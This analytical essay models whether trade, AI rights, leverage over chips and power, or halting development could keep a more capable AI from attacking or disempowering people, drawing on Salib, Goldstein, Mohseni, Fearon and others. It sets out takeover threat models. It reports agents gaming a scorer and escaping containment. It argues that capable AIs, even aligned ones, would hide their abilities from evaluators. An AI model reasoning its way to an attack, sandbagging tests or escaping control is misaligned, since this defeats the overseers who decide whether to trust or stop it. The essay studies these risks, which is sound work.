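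Even with endless trade, the new game has two equilibria. Both sides trade if each expects the other to trade, and both attack if each expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein call this a *stag hunt*, another name for the assurance game. In the usual story, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each settles for a hare if he doubts the other will turn up.

Suppose trade is worth 5,100 to the AI. It gets nothing if people attack while it is trying to trade, but it is guaranteed at least 1,000 if it attacks. It should therefore trade only if it is at least about 91 percent sure that people will not attack. That threshold falls to 50 percent if trade is worth 6,000, and to 9 percent if trade is worth 15,000. Trade has to be worth much more than 5,000 before two suspicious parties can rely on it.

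Salib and Goldstein sensibly answer that people should grant the rights early, while they could still dominate the AI. People would give up something by sharing the gains from trade with a system they could exploit, so doing it would be better evidence of their intentions than a statement. This would probably help, though an AI might still wonder whether people would be as generous once they feared it.

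Evidence from human history suggests that trade reduces violence, but it is not decisive. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. All these cases also involve people, who have other reasons not to kill one another.

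### Why an AI might hire people who are worse at everything

Trade can last only if people have something to sell. At first they could sell land, computers and power stations, but Salib and Goldstein point out that these sales end once the AI owns everything it can use better than people can. After that, people would have only their labor to sell. They may remain better than AIs at some jobs for a while, perhaps because robots are clumsy or good training data is scarce, but Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to do every valuable job more efficiently.

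Trade could continue even then. Salib and Goldstein imagine a tax lawyer named Alice who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

Betty has a *comparative advantage* in preparing tax returns because the work she gives up to do it is less valuable. Salib and Goldstein, following the economist Noah Smith, apply this idea to an AI that cares mainly about finding prime numbers. The AI could maintain its own servers better than any person could, but it may prefer to pay people for the repairs if controlling repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have another use for that time.

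Alice is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so Salib and Goldstein think it would be short of something else, probably chips or energy. Whether the AI gains from hiring humans depends on which of these is scarce. Suppose that cleaning a server room takes the AI's robots one hour of chip time and 1 unit of energy. A human cleaner uses no chip time but needs 5 units of energy, including food and heating. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

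| What is scarce | Value of an hour of chip time | Value of a unit of energy | Cost if the AI does the job | Cost of the cleaner's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| **Energy** | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 50 |

An AI short of chips can pay the cleaner well and still gain from the trade. An AI short of energy would not hire anyone, and Salib and Goldstein accept that its incentive would be to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, for instance by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips instead. That could happen, but taking the power people already use might be quicker.

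Filan raised two further problems. First, comparative advantage guarantees that some wage would suit the employer, but that wage may be too low to live on. In the first row of the table, the AI would gain by paying up to 10.1 for the job, yet wages could fall below the cost of food if billions of people competed for a few such jobs. Second, the AI would have to explain the job. If its servers were so delicate that only one kind of broom was safe on each part, giving instructions might cost more than the cleaning was worth. Salib agreed that both could happen and wanted economists to work out when.

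A more basic difficulty is that comparative advantage, which shows that both sides can gain by trading, assumes that each owns its labor and property and can refuse a bad offer. Alice pays Betty because she can't force Betty to work for nothing. An AI with overwhelming force might prefer to keep people alive and take their work on its own terms, as the masters in Gauthier's story did until they no longer wanted to pay for guards.

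As a real example of a strong party that trades, Salib told Filan that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources but doesn't, because war would cost something and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. In 1954, however, the CIA organized the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, whose land reform had taken land from an American fruit company. The United States didn't destroy Guatemala and kept trading with it, but it used force to get a government it preferred.

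Salib and Goldstein's model of trade leaves out limited coercion. The players can only deal fairly, cheat in a small way or try to disempower each other permanently. A much stronger AI might prefer limited coercion to any of these, and although people would survive it, they would not be containing the AI.

### Too early or too late

In a comment on pataphor's *When the AI Dam Breaks* (2025), williawa argues that the proposal fails at every level of capability. If AIs stay near the human level, people can control or align them anyway, and giving them rights will only complicate matters. If AIs become vastly more capable, they can ignore the law and take over.

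Williawa compares the second case to a king who owns a trillion dollars in gold in a country of a billion very poor people. The king respects their right to their rags and mud huts, but he has only three guards with batons. The people will not respect his right to the gold, because they would be better off without this mutual respect for property. Pataphor replies that this already describes the present, when people own nearly everything and AIs have almost nothing to lose by attacking. That is a fair argument for giving AIs a stake while people still have strong guards, but it doesn't explain why the AIs would be satisfied with that stake once the guards were weak.

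Salib and Goldstein answer that there is a wide middle range between these extremes. They do not think control is assured even over human-level AI. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports their view, because OpenAI failed to contain the agents responsible even though they were not vastly superhuman.

Rights may not have helped, because the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer within a few days, and the right to own property would probably have given them little reason to stop. The trade model assumes an AI with lasting goals that money can advance. Many systems that escape control may not have such goals, so developers would still need good containment even if the model were right about the systems that do.

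Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to do better by attacking humans than by trading with them. It would either face almost no risk of defeat or serious damage, or have so few limits on its resources that it never needed to hire anyone. They add that an AI's time becomes more valuable as it gets more capable, so it may gain more from leaving lesser tasks to people.

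The calculation with *w* suggests that they overstate this. At δ = 0.999 and 3 per exchange, an AI with a 61 percent chance of winning would attack, even though attacking would end all trade and carry a 39 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. The AI has to be as powerful as they describe only if trade is worth almost as much as the prize, or more. The middle range exists, but nobody knows how wide it is, and its width depends on people's usefulness as much as on the AI's strength.

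As the one exception, Williawa allows that a mildly superhuman AI might accept a deal if it dislikes risk or cares little about the distant future. The finding that impatience undermines trade assumes that the AI gets the prize at once, so it does not rule out this exception. If the AI had to stop trading and then wait 1,000 rounds for its prize of 5,000, the prize would be worth only about 1,840 at δ = 0.999, compared with 3,000 for trade. An impatient AI is therefore dangerous when it can win quickly, but otherwise it should be fairly easy to persuade it to accept a deal.

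People could widen the middle range by making victory less valuable. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. Losing that production would hurt the AI much more than people, who can live without such chips. If the system cut the prize from 5,000 to 2,500, an AI with δ = 0.999 that gained 3 from each exchange would not attack even if it were sure to win. With a gain of 1, the AI would attack only if its chance of winning exceeded 40 percent, up from 20 percent. But the system would work only if the AI could not disable it before attacking.

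An off switch also means that an AI has a lot to lose from conflict, but some experts fear that AI rights would make it illegal to use one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights conflict all the time, and that courts could balance an AI's rights against public safety as they do in those cases. Salib likewise told Filan that shutdown could remain the most severe of a range of penalties. This approach seems right, because the switch would give people no leverage if they could never use it, but the AI would again have a reason to attack if they could use it whenever they liked.

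*Against Coercion* (2026) extends the bargain to superintelligent AI. It proposes that such an AI should have an inalienable right to its own weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and argues that a violent takeover would then be an inefficient strategy. But an AI that people could not harm would gain little from their promise to leave it alone. It would have a selfish reason to keep the bargain only if people still had something it wanted to buy.

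## When the AI no longer needs people

Suppose human technicians repair the servers that an AI runs on. If they walked out, the servers would gradually fail, so the AI has a reason to pay them and leave their town alone. Once robots can do the repairs, that reason disappears, even if the AI has not become more intelligent.

Mohseni uses a bargaining model to work out how much an AI must rely on people for both sides to gain from cooperating. The answer depends less on the AI's intelligence than one might expect.

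### Dividing one unit of resources

In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for everything both could use, such as land, energy and materials. Neither side can use what the other gets. The table lists the other main quantities, with invented values for the examples below.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | What the AI would produce with all the resources and full human cooperation | 100 |
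| **Independence (θ)** | The fraction of that output it could still produce without human cooperation | Varies |
| **Share that sustains human work** | The least that people need to keep working and maintain their institutions and infrastructure | 0.05 |
| **Share people need** | The share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI | 0.25 |
| **Cost people can impose (γ)** | What the AI would lose to human retaliation if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its capability | Varies |

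Before the AI exists, people have the whole unit of resources. The AI makes resources more productive when people use them, so people can live equally well on less. If resources become four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them.

Assume for now that the AI cares only about its own output and that people cannot damage it. It will then give people resources only to keep them working. At θ = 0.6, the AI produces 60 without people. If it gives them a quarter of the resources, they keep working and it produces 75 with the rest, so both sides gain. At θ = 0.8, it produces 80 without them, so it would lose by accepting a deal that left it with 75.

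Both sides can gain only if 1 − θ is greater than the share people need. In the example, exchange stops protecting people once θ reaches 0.75. (1 − θ must also exceed the share that sustains human work, but here that share is smaller.)

The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition. At θ = 0.6, an AI with a capability of 10,000 produces 6,000 alone and 7,500 if it gives people a quarter of the resources. It is a hundred times as capable as the first AI, but the deal raises its output by the same 25%. So a vastly superhuman AI could have a selfish reason to treat people well, and a human-level AI could have no such reason if it had enough good robots.

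People can therefore have some leverage over an AI more capable than they are, as long as it needs them. This is only mildly reassuring, because Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will also depend less on people.

Economic growth would help by reducing the share of resources people need. If AI made resources 100 times as productive, people could live as they did before on only a hundredth of them. The share that sustains human work, 0.05, would then be larger than the share people need to live, so exchange could protect people until θ reached 0.95. But at θ = 1, a selfish AI loses by giving people anything, even a hundredth. Comparative advantage doesn't solve this either. It implies that people can add to the AI's output, but not that their contribution is worth the share they need.

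### Adding the damage people can do

People can also protect themselves by threatening to damage the AI. A deal can then leave both sides better off and let people keep their old standard of living, if 1 − θ + γ is greater than the share they need.

| Capability | θ | Damage people can do | γ | AI's output without a deal | AI's output if people get a quarter | Does the AI prefer the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
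| 100 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 75 | No |
| 100 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.2 | 70 | 75 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.1 | 160 | 150 | No |

In the third row, the AI hardly needs people, but the threat of the damage they can do still protects them. In the last row, the AI's capability has doubled while the damage people can do has stayed the same, so the threat no longer protects them. With these figures, the threat stops protecting people when the AI's capability reaches about 133.

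People could avoid this problem with threats that grow with the AI. If they could disable a fifth of its chips, however many it had, γ would stay near 0.2. A threat to destroy one particular data center would weaken with every new one the AI built.

If protection rests mainly on threats, the AI has a reason to want people gone. The AI in the third row would produce 90 if people did not exist, but only 75 under the deal. It is like a shopkeeper who pays protection money and would be glad to see the gang arrested. Mohseni therefore doesn't count such an arrangement as mutually beneficial, though it might still keep the peace.

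### A deal can leave people worse off than before

People may not get a deal that leaves them better off than they were before AI, even when one exists. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if negotiations failed, and an AI can lower that point for people. Failed negotiations might lead to a war, or the AI might buy up the land and energy that people relied on.

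Suppose that people's life before AI was worth 100 to them, and that failed negotiations would leave them with 50. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait longer or commit to a final offer, it can offer them barely more than 50. In the example above, the AI would give up less than a tenth of the resources in this deal.

This can happen even at θ = 0, when the AI can produce nothing without people. The AI still has to give people enough to keep them working, but that may be much less than they had before.

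Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. In about 62 percent of them, some division of resources would have benefited both sides even if the AI was completely selfish. The two sides agreed on such a division in only about 37 percent, because the AI often had enough bargaining power to insist on something worse for people. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they don't show how likely a good outcome is.

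In another of Mohseni's examples, the AI gains independence and bargaining power as it becomes more capable. People fall below their old standard of living when θ is only about 0.34, although a deal that would benefit both sides remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67. Between those two points, people are already worse off than before, even though the AI still depends on them for a third or more of its output.

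One objection is that an AI that doesn't need people could leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. It would have no reason to help or harm them. But the objection holds only if the AI and people don't want the same resources, and an AI with open-ended goals could probably find a use for any land or energy that people had.

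A mild version of this competition is already happening in the American building industry. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reports that contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November, while those who work on data centers, factories and offices added 80,600. Data center developers can pay electricians and plumbers more than homebuilders can, so they can outbid homebuyers for this labor without being hostile to them. The effect of data centers may be modest, since one economist quoted in the article blames the housing slump mostly on high mortgage rates and house prices.

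### Leverage belongs to whoever cannot be undercut

Mohseni finds that when several AIs bid for people's help, the competition raises the human share of resources, but never above 1 − θ. At θ = 0.9, an AI that offered people more than a tenth of the resources would do better without them, so people would still fall short if they needed a quarter.

Competition among people weakens their bargaining position. Suppose an AI needs one town to run a power station, and two identical towns could do it. Each town was worth 10 to its residents before AI and would be worth 4 without a deal. If one town asks for 9, the other can ask for 8, and so on until the price reaches 4. The station may be worth 1,000 to the AI, but neither town can get more than 4 while the other will accept 4. If the towns negotiated together, they could hold out for much more.

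Leverage therefore requires a *chokepoint*, something the AI needs and can get from only one person or group. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing and supply chains that an AI depends on. This group stays better off than it was before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people. Everyone else already depends on the AI's goodwill at θ = 0.5.

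The gap between the two groups arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and loses more from conflict. With the elite's figures, the majority would also be safe at θ = 0.5. But the assumptions are reasonable, since people who are easy to replace usually have less bargaining power.

Governments that want to control AI through its chips have to consider who would hold that control. A few companies or officials might be able to restrain an AI and use the same leverage to enrich themselves. The problem remains even if AI is a tool with no goals of its own, because everyone else would then be bargaining with its owners.

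### Mitochondria and draft horses

In biology, partnerships between very unequal parties can last. Mitochondria, which supply energy to most complex cells, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells more than a billion years ago. But most of their genes moved to the host cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over the mitochondria.

At least one group of organisms later lost its mitochondria. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* describes how researchers searched the genome of one member of *Monocercomonoides*, a genus of single-celled organisms that live in animal guts, and found no trace of the proteins that mitochondria need. According to *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, two related species have also lost theirs, and the loss probably dates back about 100 million years.

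Mitochondria normally help cells make iron-sulfur clusters, which many proteins need to work. *Monocercomonoides*, which has no mitochondria, instead uses machinery that originally came from bacteria. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* concludes that its ancestors probably acquired this machinery before they lost the mitochondrion, because its closest relative has similar machinery and still has a reduced mitochondrion. The relative's case suggests that a host can keep a partner such as the mitochondrion long after acquiring a replacement, so continued cooperation is weak evidence that the stronger side still needs the weaker one.

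Draft horses declined much faster. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work. Farmers had less reason to breed and feed the animals, even though they didn't hate them.

Horses had little leverage even when farms could not run without them, because a farmer could always buy another horse. People have large advantages over horses because they can own the tractors, form unions, pass laws and see a replacement coming. But these advantages protect people only if they use them in time, and owning the tractors helps only if somebody enforces their property rights. Many horses are alive today because people enjoy riding them or are fond of them, and that protection doesn't depend on usefulness.

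### Governments that need their citizens less

People also have leverage over the institutions they would need to contain an AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People have money to spend because someone needs their work and pays them for it.

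Governments have likewise depended on their citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why states educated their populations and gave more people the vote. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to do either. Mohseni cites research by the political scientist Michael Ross similarly suggesting that states that rely little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

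Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute disempowerment*. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while losing influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI systems use those resources more profitably.

Citizens as a whole could lose power even if every AI stayed contained and followed its owner's orders. Containment could also weaken as this happened. A company that closely supervised its AI would be slower than a rival that let its AI decide, and competition might force it to relax its controls. A government that depended on taxing both companies would be reluctant to shut either down.

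Kulveit and colleagues probably underrate how durable established institutions can be. Norway earns a great deal from oil but remains a highly accountable democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Retired people also do well in many democracies without working. Neither case is a full test, because Norway still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, and retired people vote and have working relatives who expect to retire too.

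*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. They do assume this, and a long pause would give people time to adapt. But AI has progressed so fast in 2026 that it would be unwise to count on a pause.

### What AI still needs from people in late 2026

AI systems could not keep themselves running without people today. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, debate when that will change. Cotra guesses that sustaining the present AI population takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has measured this, so she would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

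*Chips* are probably the clearest chokepoint. The Taiwanese company TSMC had 72.5 percent of the market for making other companies' chips in the second quarter of 2026, and AI demand was keeping its most advanced production lines fully occupied, Focus Taiwan reported. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that much of the knowledge needed to run such factories exists only in their workers' heads. If those workers all vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

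This dependence would take time to hurt an AI. AI Impacts estimates that the graphics processors that run AI last about five to seven years. If they last six years and their ages are evenly spread, an AI that couldn't replace them would lose about a sixth in the first year. Its independence would look high over a month and very low over a decade. A single figure for θ doesn't show this difference, which matters because people would also suffer during a long standoff.

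*Electricity* would give people leverage much sooner, because a data center without its own supply stops almost at once when its power is cut. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world's electricity. The fast memory that AI chips need will probably be in short supply until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and some American developers are building their own gas-fired power stations because connecting to the grid takes too long. These developers will depend less on the grid, but they still need people to build and run the stations.

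Data center construction also depends on people. In the 12 American states building the most data centers, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose nearly 7 percent a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4 percent for workers nationally, according to a KPMG analysis that Osmonbekov cites. These workers have some bargaining power, but developers also pay to bring in crews from other parts of the country, so no single crew could halt construction by refusing to work.

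Research direction seems to be the fastest-shrinking human contribution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

AI has since taken on more of the work inside Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article on figures Anthropic published in September, reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude models rated how much of each task Claude did, so the figures are better evidence of a trend than of an exact level.

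Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

AI therefore needs people more for physical work than for thinking. Cotra defines a *self-sufficient* AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. That would require robots to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and repair one another. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees less than a 10 percent chance of it happening in the next 20. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands or work for years without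 expensive repairs. Cotra thinks robots' limited intelligence holds them back more than their bodies do, so she expects better AI to solve much of the problem.

Even with a forecast of 50 years, people could lose their leverage sooner. In the example with a quarter share, a selfish AI no longer has a reason to pay people enough at θ = 0.75, long before it is fully self-sufficient. Cotra also warns that AI systems might take over while they still need people for important physical tasks. If they needed only a few thousand people, they might find enough willing helpers or force people to work.

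### Could people keep finding new work?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that automation can keep creating new tasks for people as it takes over old ones. If so, AI might continue to depend on people. In Lee's example, a robot fixed to a factory floor does 99 percent of a job cheaply, while a person brings it parts and repairs it. Companies might find this cheaper than building a robot that can do everything, and could then expand production while still hiring people for the last 1 percent.

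That small remainder could be very important. If a factory stops whenever nobody is there to clear a jam, its whole output depends on the person who clears jams, so θ may stay low even though robots do nearly all the work.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that new technology will keep creating new work for people. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate. AI can increasingly do both. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, creating more tasks doesn't necessarily create more work for people. This argument is already strong for office work but weaker for physical work such as repairing a machine in a cramped tunnel.

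People might also keep jobs that others value because a human does them, such as nursing or performing music. These jobs could support a large economy among people, but they give people no leverage over an AI that has no interest in human company.

New tasks would not give people leverage if almost anyone could do them. An AI might need somebody to clear jams in every factory on Earth and still pay very little, because billions of people could do the job. To gain leverage, the workers would need rare skills or an organization that could stop others from undercutting them.

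## Bargaining while the balance of power shifts

People who control a chokepoint could get good terms from an AI today, but the AI may need them less next year and would then have a reason to reopen the deal. A wide gap in power can produce a lasting bargain as long as the gap stays the same, though perhaps a poor one for the weaker side. If the gap is changing, terms that suit both sides now may soon be worse for one of them than what it could get by fighting.

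Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, because a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Fearon used it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why sensible governments sometimes fight. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division should always be better for both than a war. Fearon saw two main reasons they might still fail to agree on one. Each side may hide its strength or resolve, so the other misjudges it, or the two may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

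### A war that both sides would rather avoid

In a simple model, people and an AI have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. The winner of a war in either year gets everything from then on. People would win with probability 0.9 this year but only 0.3 next year. Each side loses a small amount *c* in a war, whichever year it happens.

If people fight now, they expect to get 0.9 of both years' prizes minus the cost of war, c, for a total of 1.8 − c. If they wait, the AI can give them at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. Next year, a war would be worth only 0.3 − c to them, so the AI would have no reason to offer them more than that. Waiting therefore brings them at most 1.3 − c, so they do better by fighting now.

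| Chance of winning now | Chance next year | Fighting now | Waiting, at best | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 − c | 1.3 − c | Fight |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 − c | 1.3 − c | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 − c | 1.8 − c | Either |

People are more willing to fight in the first row than in the second, even though they start out stronger there. They would probably win a fight, so they already expect most of the prize, and the AI can offer them little extra this year in return for accepting less next year.

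The war is bad for the AI too. If c is 0.1, fighting now gives people 1.7 and the AI 0.1. If they instead divided each year's prize 0.9 to 0.1, people would get 1.8 and the AI 0.2. The AI would gladly promise that split, but next year it could expect 0.6 from a war, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.1. People can foresee this.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. The problem can arise without either side being greedy or mistaken about what the other wants, so better methods for reading an AI's goals would not solve it unless they revealed that the AI cared about people.

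The cost of war cancels out in the table because the AI makes next year's offer and keeps everything that peace saves. If people made that offer, they could give the AI 0.7 − c and keep 0.3 + c. They would then fight now only if c were below 0.25. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition that holds whoever makes the offers. The two sides will fight if the rising side's payoff from war is about to grow by more than peace would save. Here the AI's payoff from war grows by 0.5 and peace saves 2c. At c = 0.1, peace saves only 0.2, so even clever negotiating cannot prevent the war.

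### Fast and slow shifts

Powell's condition concerns how much power shifts from one round to the next, so a decline that leads to war when it is sudden can leave peace intact when it is spread over many rounds. Suppose the example lasts 11 years, with a prize of 1 each year, and people start with a 0.6 chance of winning. A war now is worth 6.6 − c to them. If their chance falls to 0.3 next year and stays there, waiting is worth at most 4 − c, so they fight. If it falls by only 0.03 a year, waiting is worth up to 6.7 − c, so they wait, and they keep waiting every year until their chance has reached 0.3.

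A decision not to attack can shift power if striking first is an advantage. Suppose each side would win 60 percent of the time if it struck first and 40 percent if it struck second, and each would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize by fighting. Each then needs at least 55 percent of the prize to refrain from attacking, and they cannot both have it. Fearon compares this with two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

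The rising side can sometimes prevent a war by giving up part of its future strength. In the two-year example, suppose the AI could limit itself so that people's chance of winning stayed just above 0.8. People would then accept peace, and the AI would end up with nearly 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it expects from war. Similarly, a European power that gained territory was once expected to let its rivals make gains too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

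Fearon thinks Russia's growing power made war more likely in 1914 only in combination with other causes. German leaders were willing to risk a war partly because they feared the growth of Russia's army, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

### Why people and an AI might fight

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Salib's coauthor Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with people's, and can plan around what others will do. Goldstein sees three reasons to expect their power to grow quickly: developers can make systems more capable by spending more on computing and data, some abilities seem to appear suddenly as systems grow, and AI can help improve AI. People could then expect any bargain with an AI to get worse, which would give them a reason to act early. The AI might anticipate this and strike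 first.

Uncertainty about who would win adds to the danger. Nobody has fought a war between people and AI, and a score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting the winner. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, people who think they have an 80 percent chance of winning expect to get 0.64 of the original prize, and an AI that puts its own chance at 60 percent expects 0.48. These shares add up to 1.12, more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks people are especially likely to be overconfident, because many of them doubt that an AI could ever be a serious opponent.

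A war might also be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare cities or stop at rivers because each side expects the other to do the same. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centers may be in human cities, so people would have less to offer in return for restraint.

Some concessions give the side that receives them more power to bargain later. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns believed that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over an off switch, since an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Giving an AI the right to improve itself would instead shift power to the AI, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise because even limited self-improvement would shift some.

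Shifting power does not seem to rule out a peaceful bargain. In a model by Fearon that Powell describes, states bargaining over strategic land do not fight as long as each concession changes their relative strength only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes it a great deal. Humans and an AI might therefore be able to negotiate over small, measurable steps in the AI's self-improvement, but not over one large step. This kind of peace would not comfort people much, though, because the weaker side in the model gives up a little more each round and is never quite badly enough off to fight.

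Goldstein's analysis applies to the period when people could still win a conflict with AI but know that they may soon be unable to. It doesn't cover an AI vastly stronger than humanity, which would have little or no need to bargain.

### Halting development

People could prevent an AI from becoming stronger by halting its development, without starting a war. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. People and an AI first agree on how to divide resources. People can then keep that agreement in place by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI, or they can let the transition go ahead and bargain again later. They halt it if the later agreement would give them less than the first.

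Halting can leave both people and the AI worse off than they could have been. Suppose today's agreement gives people 60 and the AI 20. A more capable AI would produce a total of 500 but would have enough bargaining power to leave people only 40. People would therefore halt, although both sides would prefer a future where people got 100 and the AI 400. Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself in advance to a later division, people would halt only when no division would be better for both sides than halting.

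Nobody yet knows how to make an AI's promise binding. An ordinary contract won't work if the AI may later be strong enough to ignore the court. Mohseni points out that any device for enforcing the promise has to bind a party that may be clever enough to get around it. The terms also depend on how strong each side is when they bargain. People should therefore try to build such a device while they can still halt.

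Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, the AI's capability grows fiftyfold between the two periods, while its later independence and bargaining power vary over a grid of values. The table shows the share of combinations on that grid in which people halt even though some later division would have been better for both sides.

| Weight the AI gives to the human payoff | Wasteful halts |
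|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

An AI with a weight of 0.8 gives people all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose when it becomes powerful enough to want some for itself. The percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose, and the weights depend on how the model measures each side's payoff, so neither can be used to estimate how likely a wasteful halt is in practice. Still, the model suggests that a fairly well-behaved AI could give people a stronger reason to stop development than a selfish one, because they would want to keep what they had.

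Mohseni treats people as one party that can stop whenever it wants. In practice, several companies and governments would have to agree to stop, and any of them might prefer to continue while the others waited. A transition could therefore go ahead even though most people expected to lose by it.

### Why even an aligned AI might hide its ability

People also need to know when to halt an AI, but a rule for halting may lead the AI to hide that information. Suppose people halt any AI that tests show to be highly capable. Continuing to operate is worth 100 to a capable AI, and hiding its ability reduces its payoff by 10. If evaluators catch 40 percent of the AIs that hide, a capable AI expects 60 − 10 = 50 from hiding and nothing from revealing its ability. Evaluators would have to catch more than 90 percent to make hiding worse for the AI than revealing its ability.

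An aligned AI faces the same choice. It has even more reason to hide its ability, because it also values the good it could do for people if they let it continue. In Mohseni's model, capable AIs therefore hide their ability whether or not they are aligned, so people can't tell whether an AI is misaligned from catching it doing this.

The result also requires that people expect to lose on average by continuing with a highly capable AI, and that such AIs be fairly rare, because otherwise people would stop trusting low scores. If people gain 10 by continuing with a weak AI and lose an average of 30 by continuing with a highly capable one, the example works as long as no more than about 36 percent of AIs are highly capable.

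The model also defines alignment narrowly, as the weight an AI gives to people's payoff. An AI that cared about people and also refused to deceive them would take the test honestly. Mohseni's result therefore identifies a bad incentive but doesn't prove that every aligned AI would cheat. Language models can already cheat, since researchers have shown that people can make them deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous capabilities.

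Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Rewarding honesty might also help. In the example, an AI that could expect more than 50 after revealing its ability, perhaps because people let it keep running under closer supervision, would have no reason to hide. But people would then have a commitment problem too, because they would have to keep their promise of a reward even after learning something alarming.

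### Treaties between the United States and Native nations

As the United States became much stronger than its Native American neighbors during the nineteenth century, the terms of its treaties with them changed. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, the colonizing powers at first made treaties because they could not defeat the Native nations. After 1812 the population balance shifted toward the settlers, and the United States used treaties to acquire land from people who rarely had any choice but to sell. It ratified about 368 treaties between 1778 and 1868, and Congress ended formal treaty-making in 1871, as American Indian magazine's *1871* recounts.

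The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, compared the number of treaties with the number of battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarizes the pattern they found:

| Period | Treaties and battles |
|---|---|
| **1790 to 1840** | Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade |
| **The next three decades** | Battles outnumbered treaties |
| **After the army's expansion in the Civil War** | Battles soared and treaties ceased |

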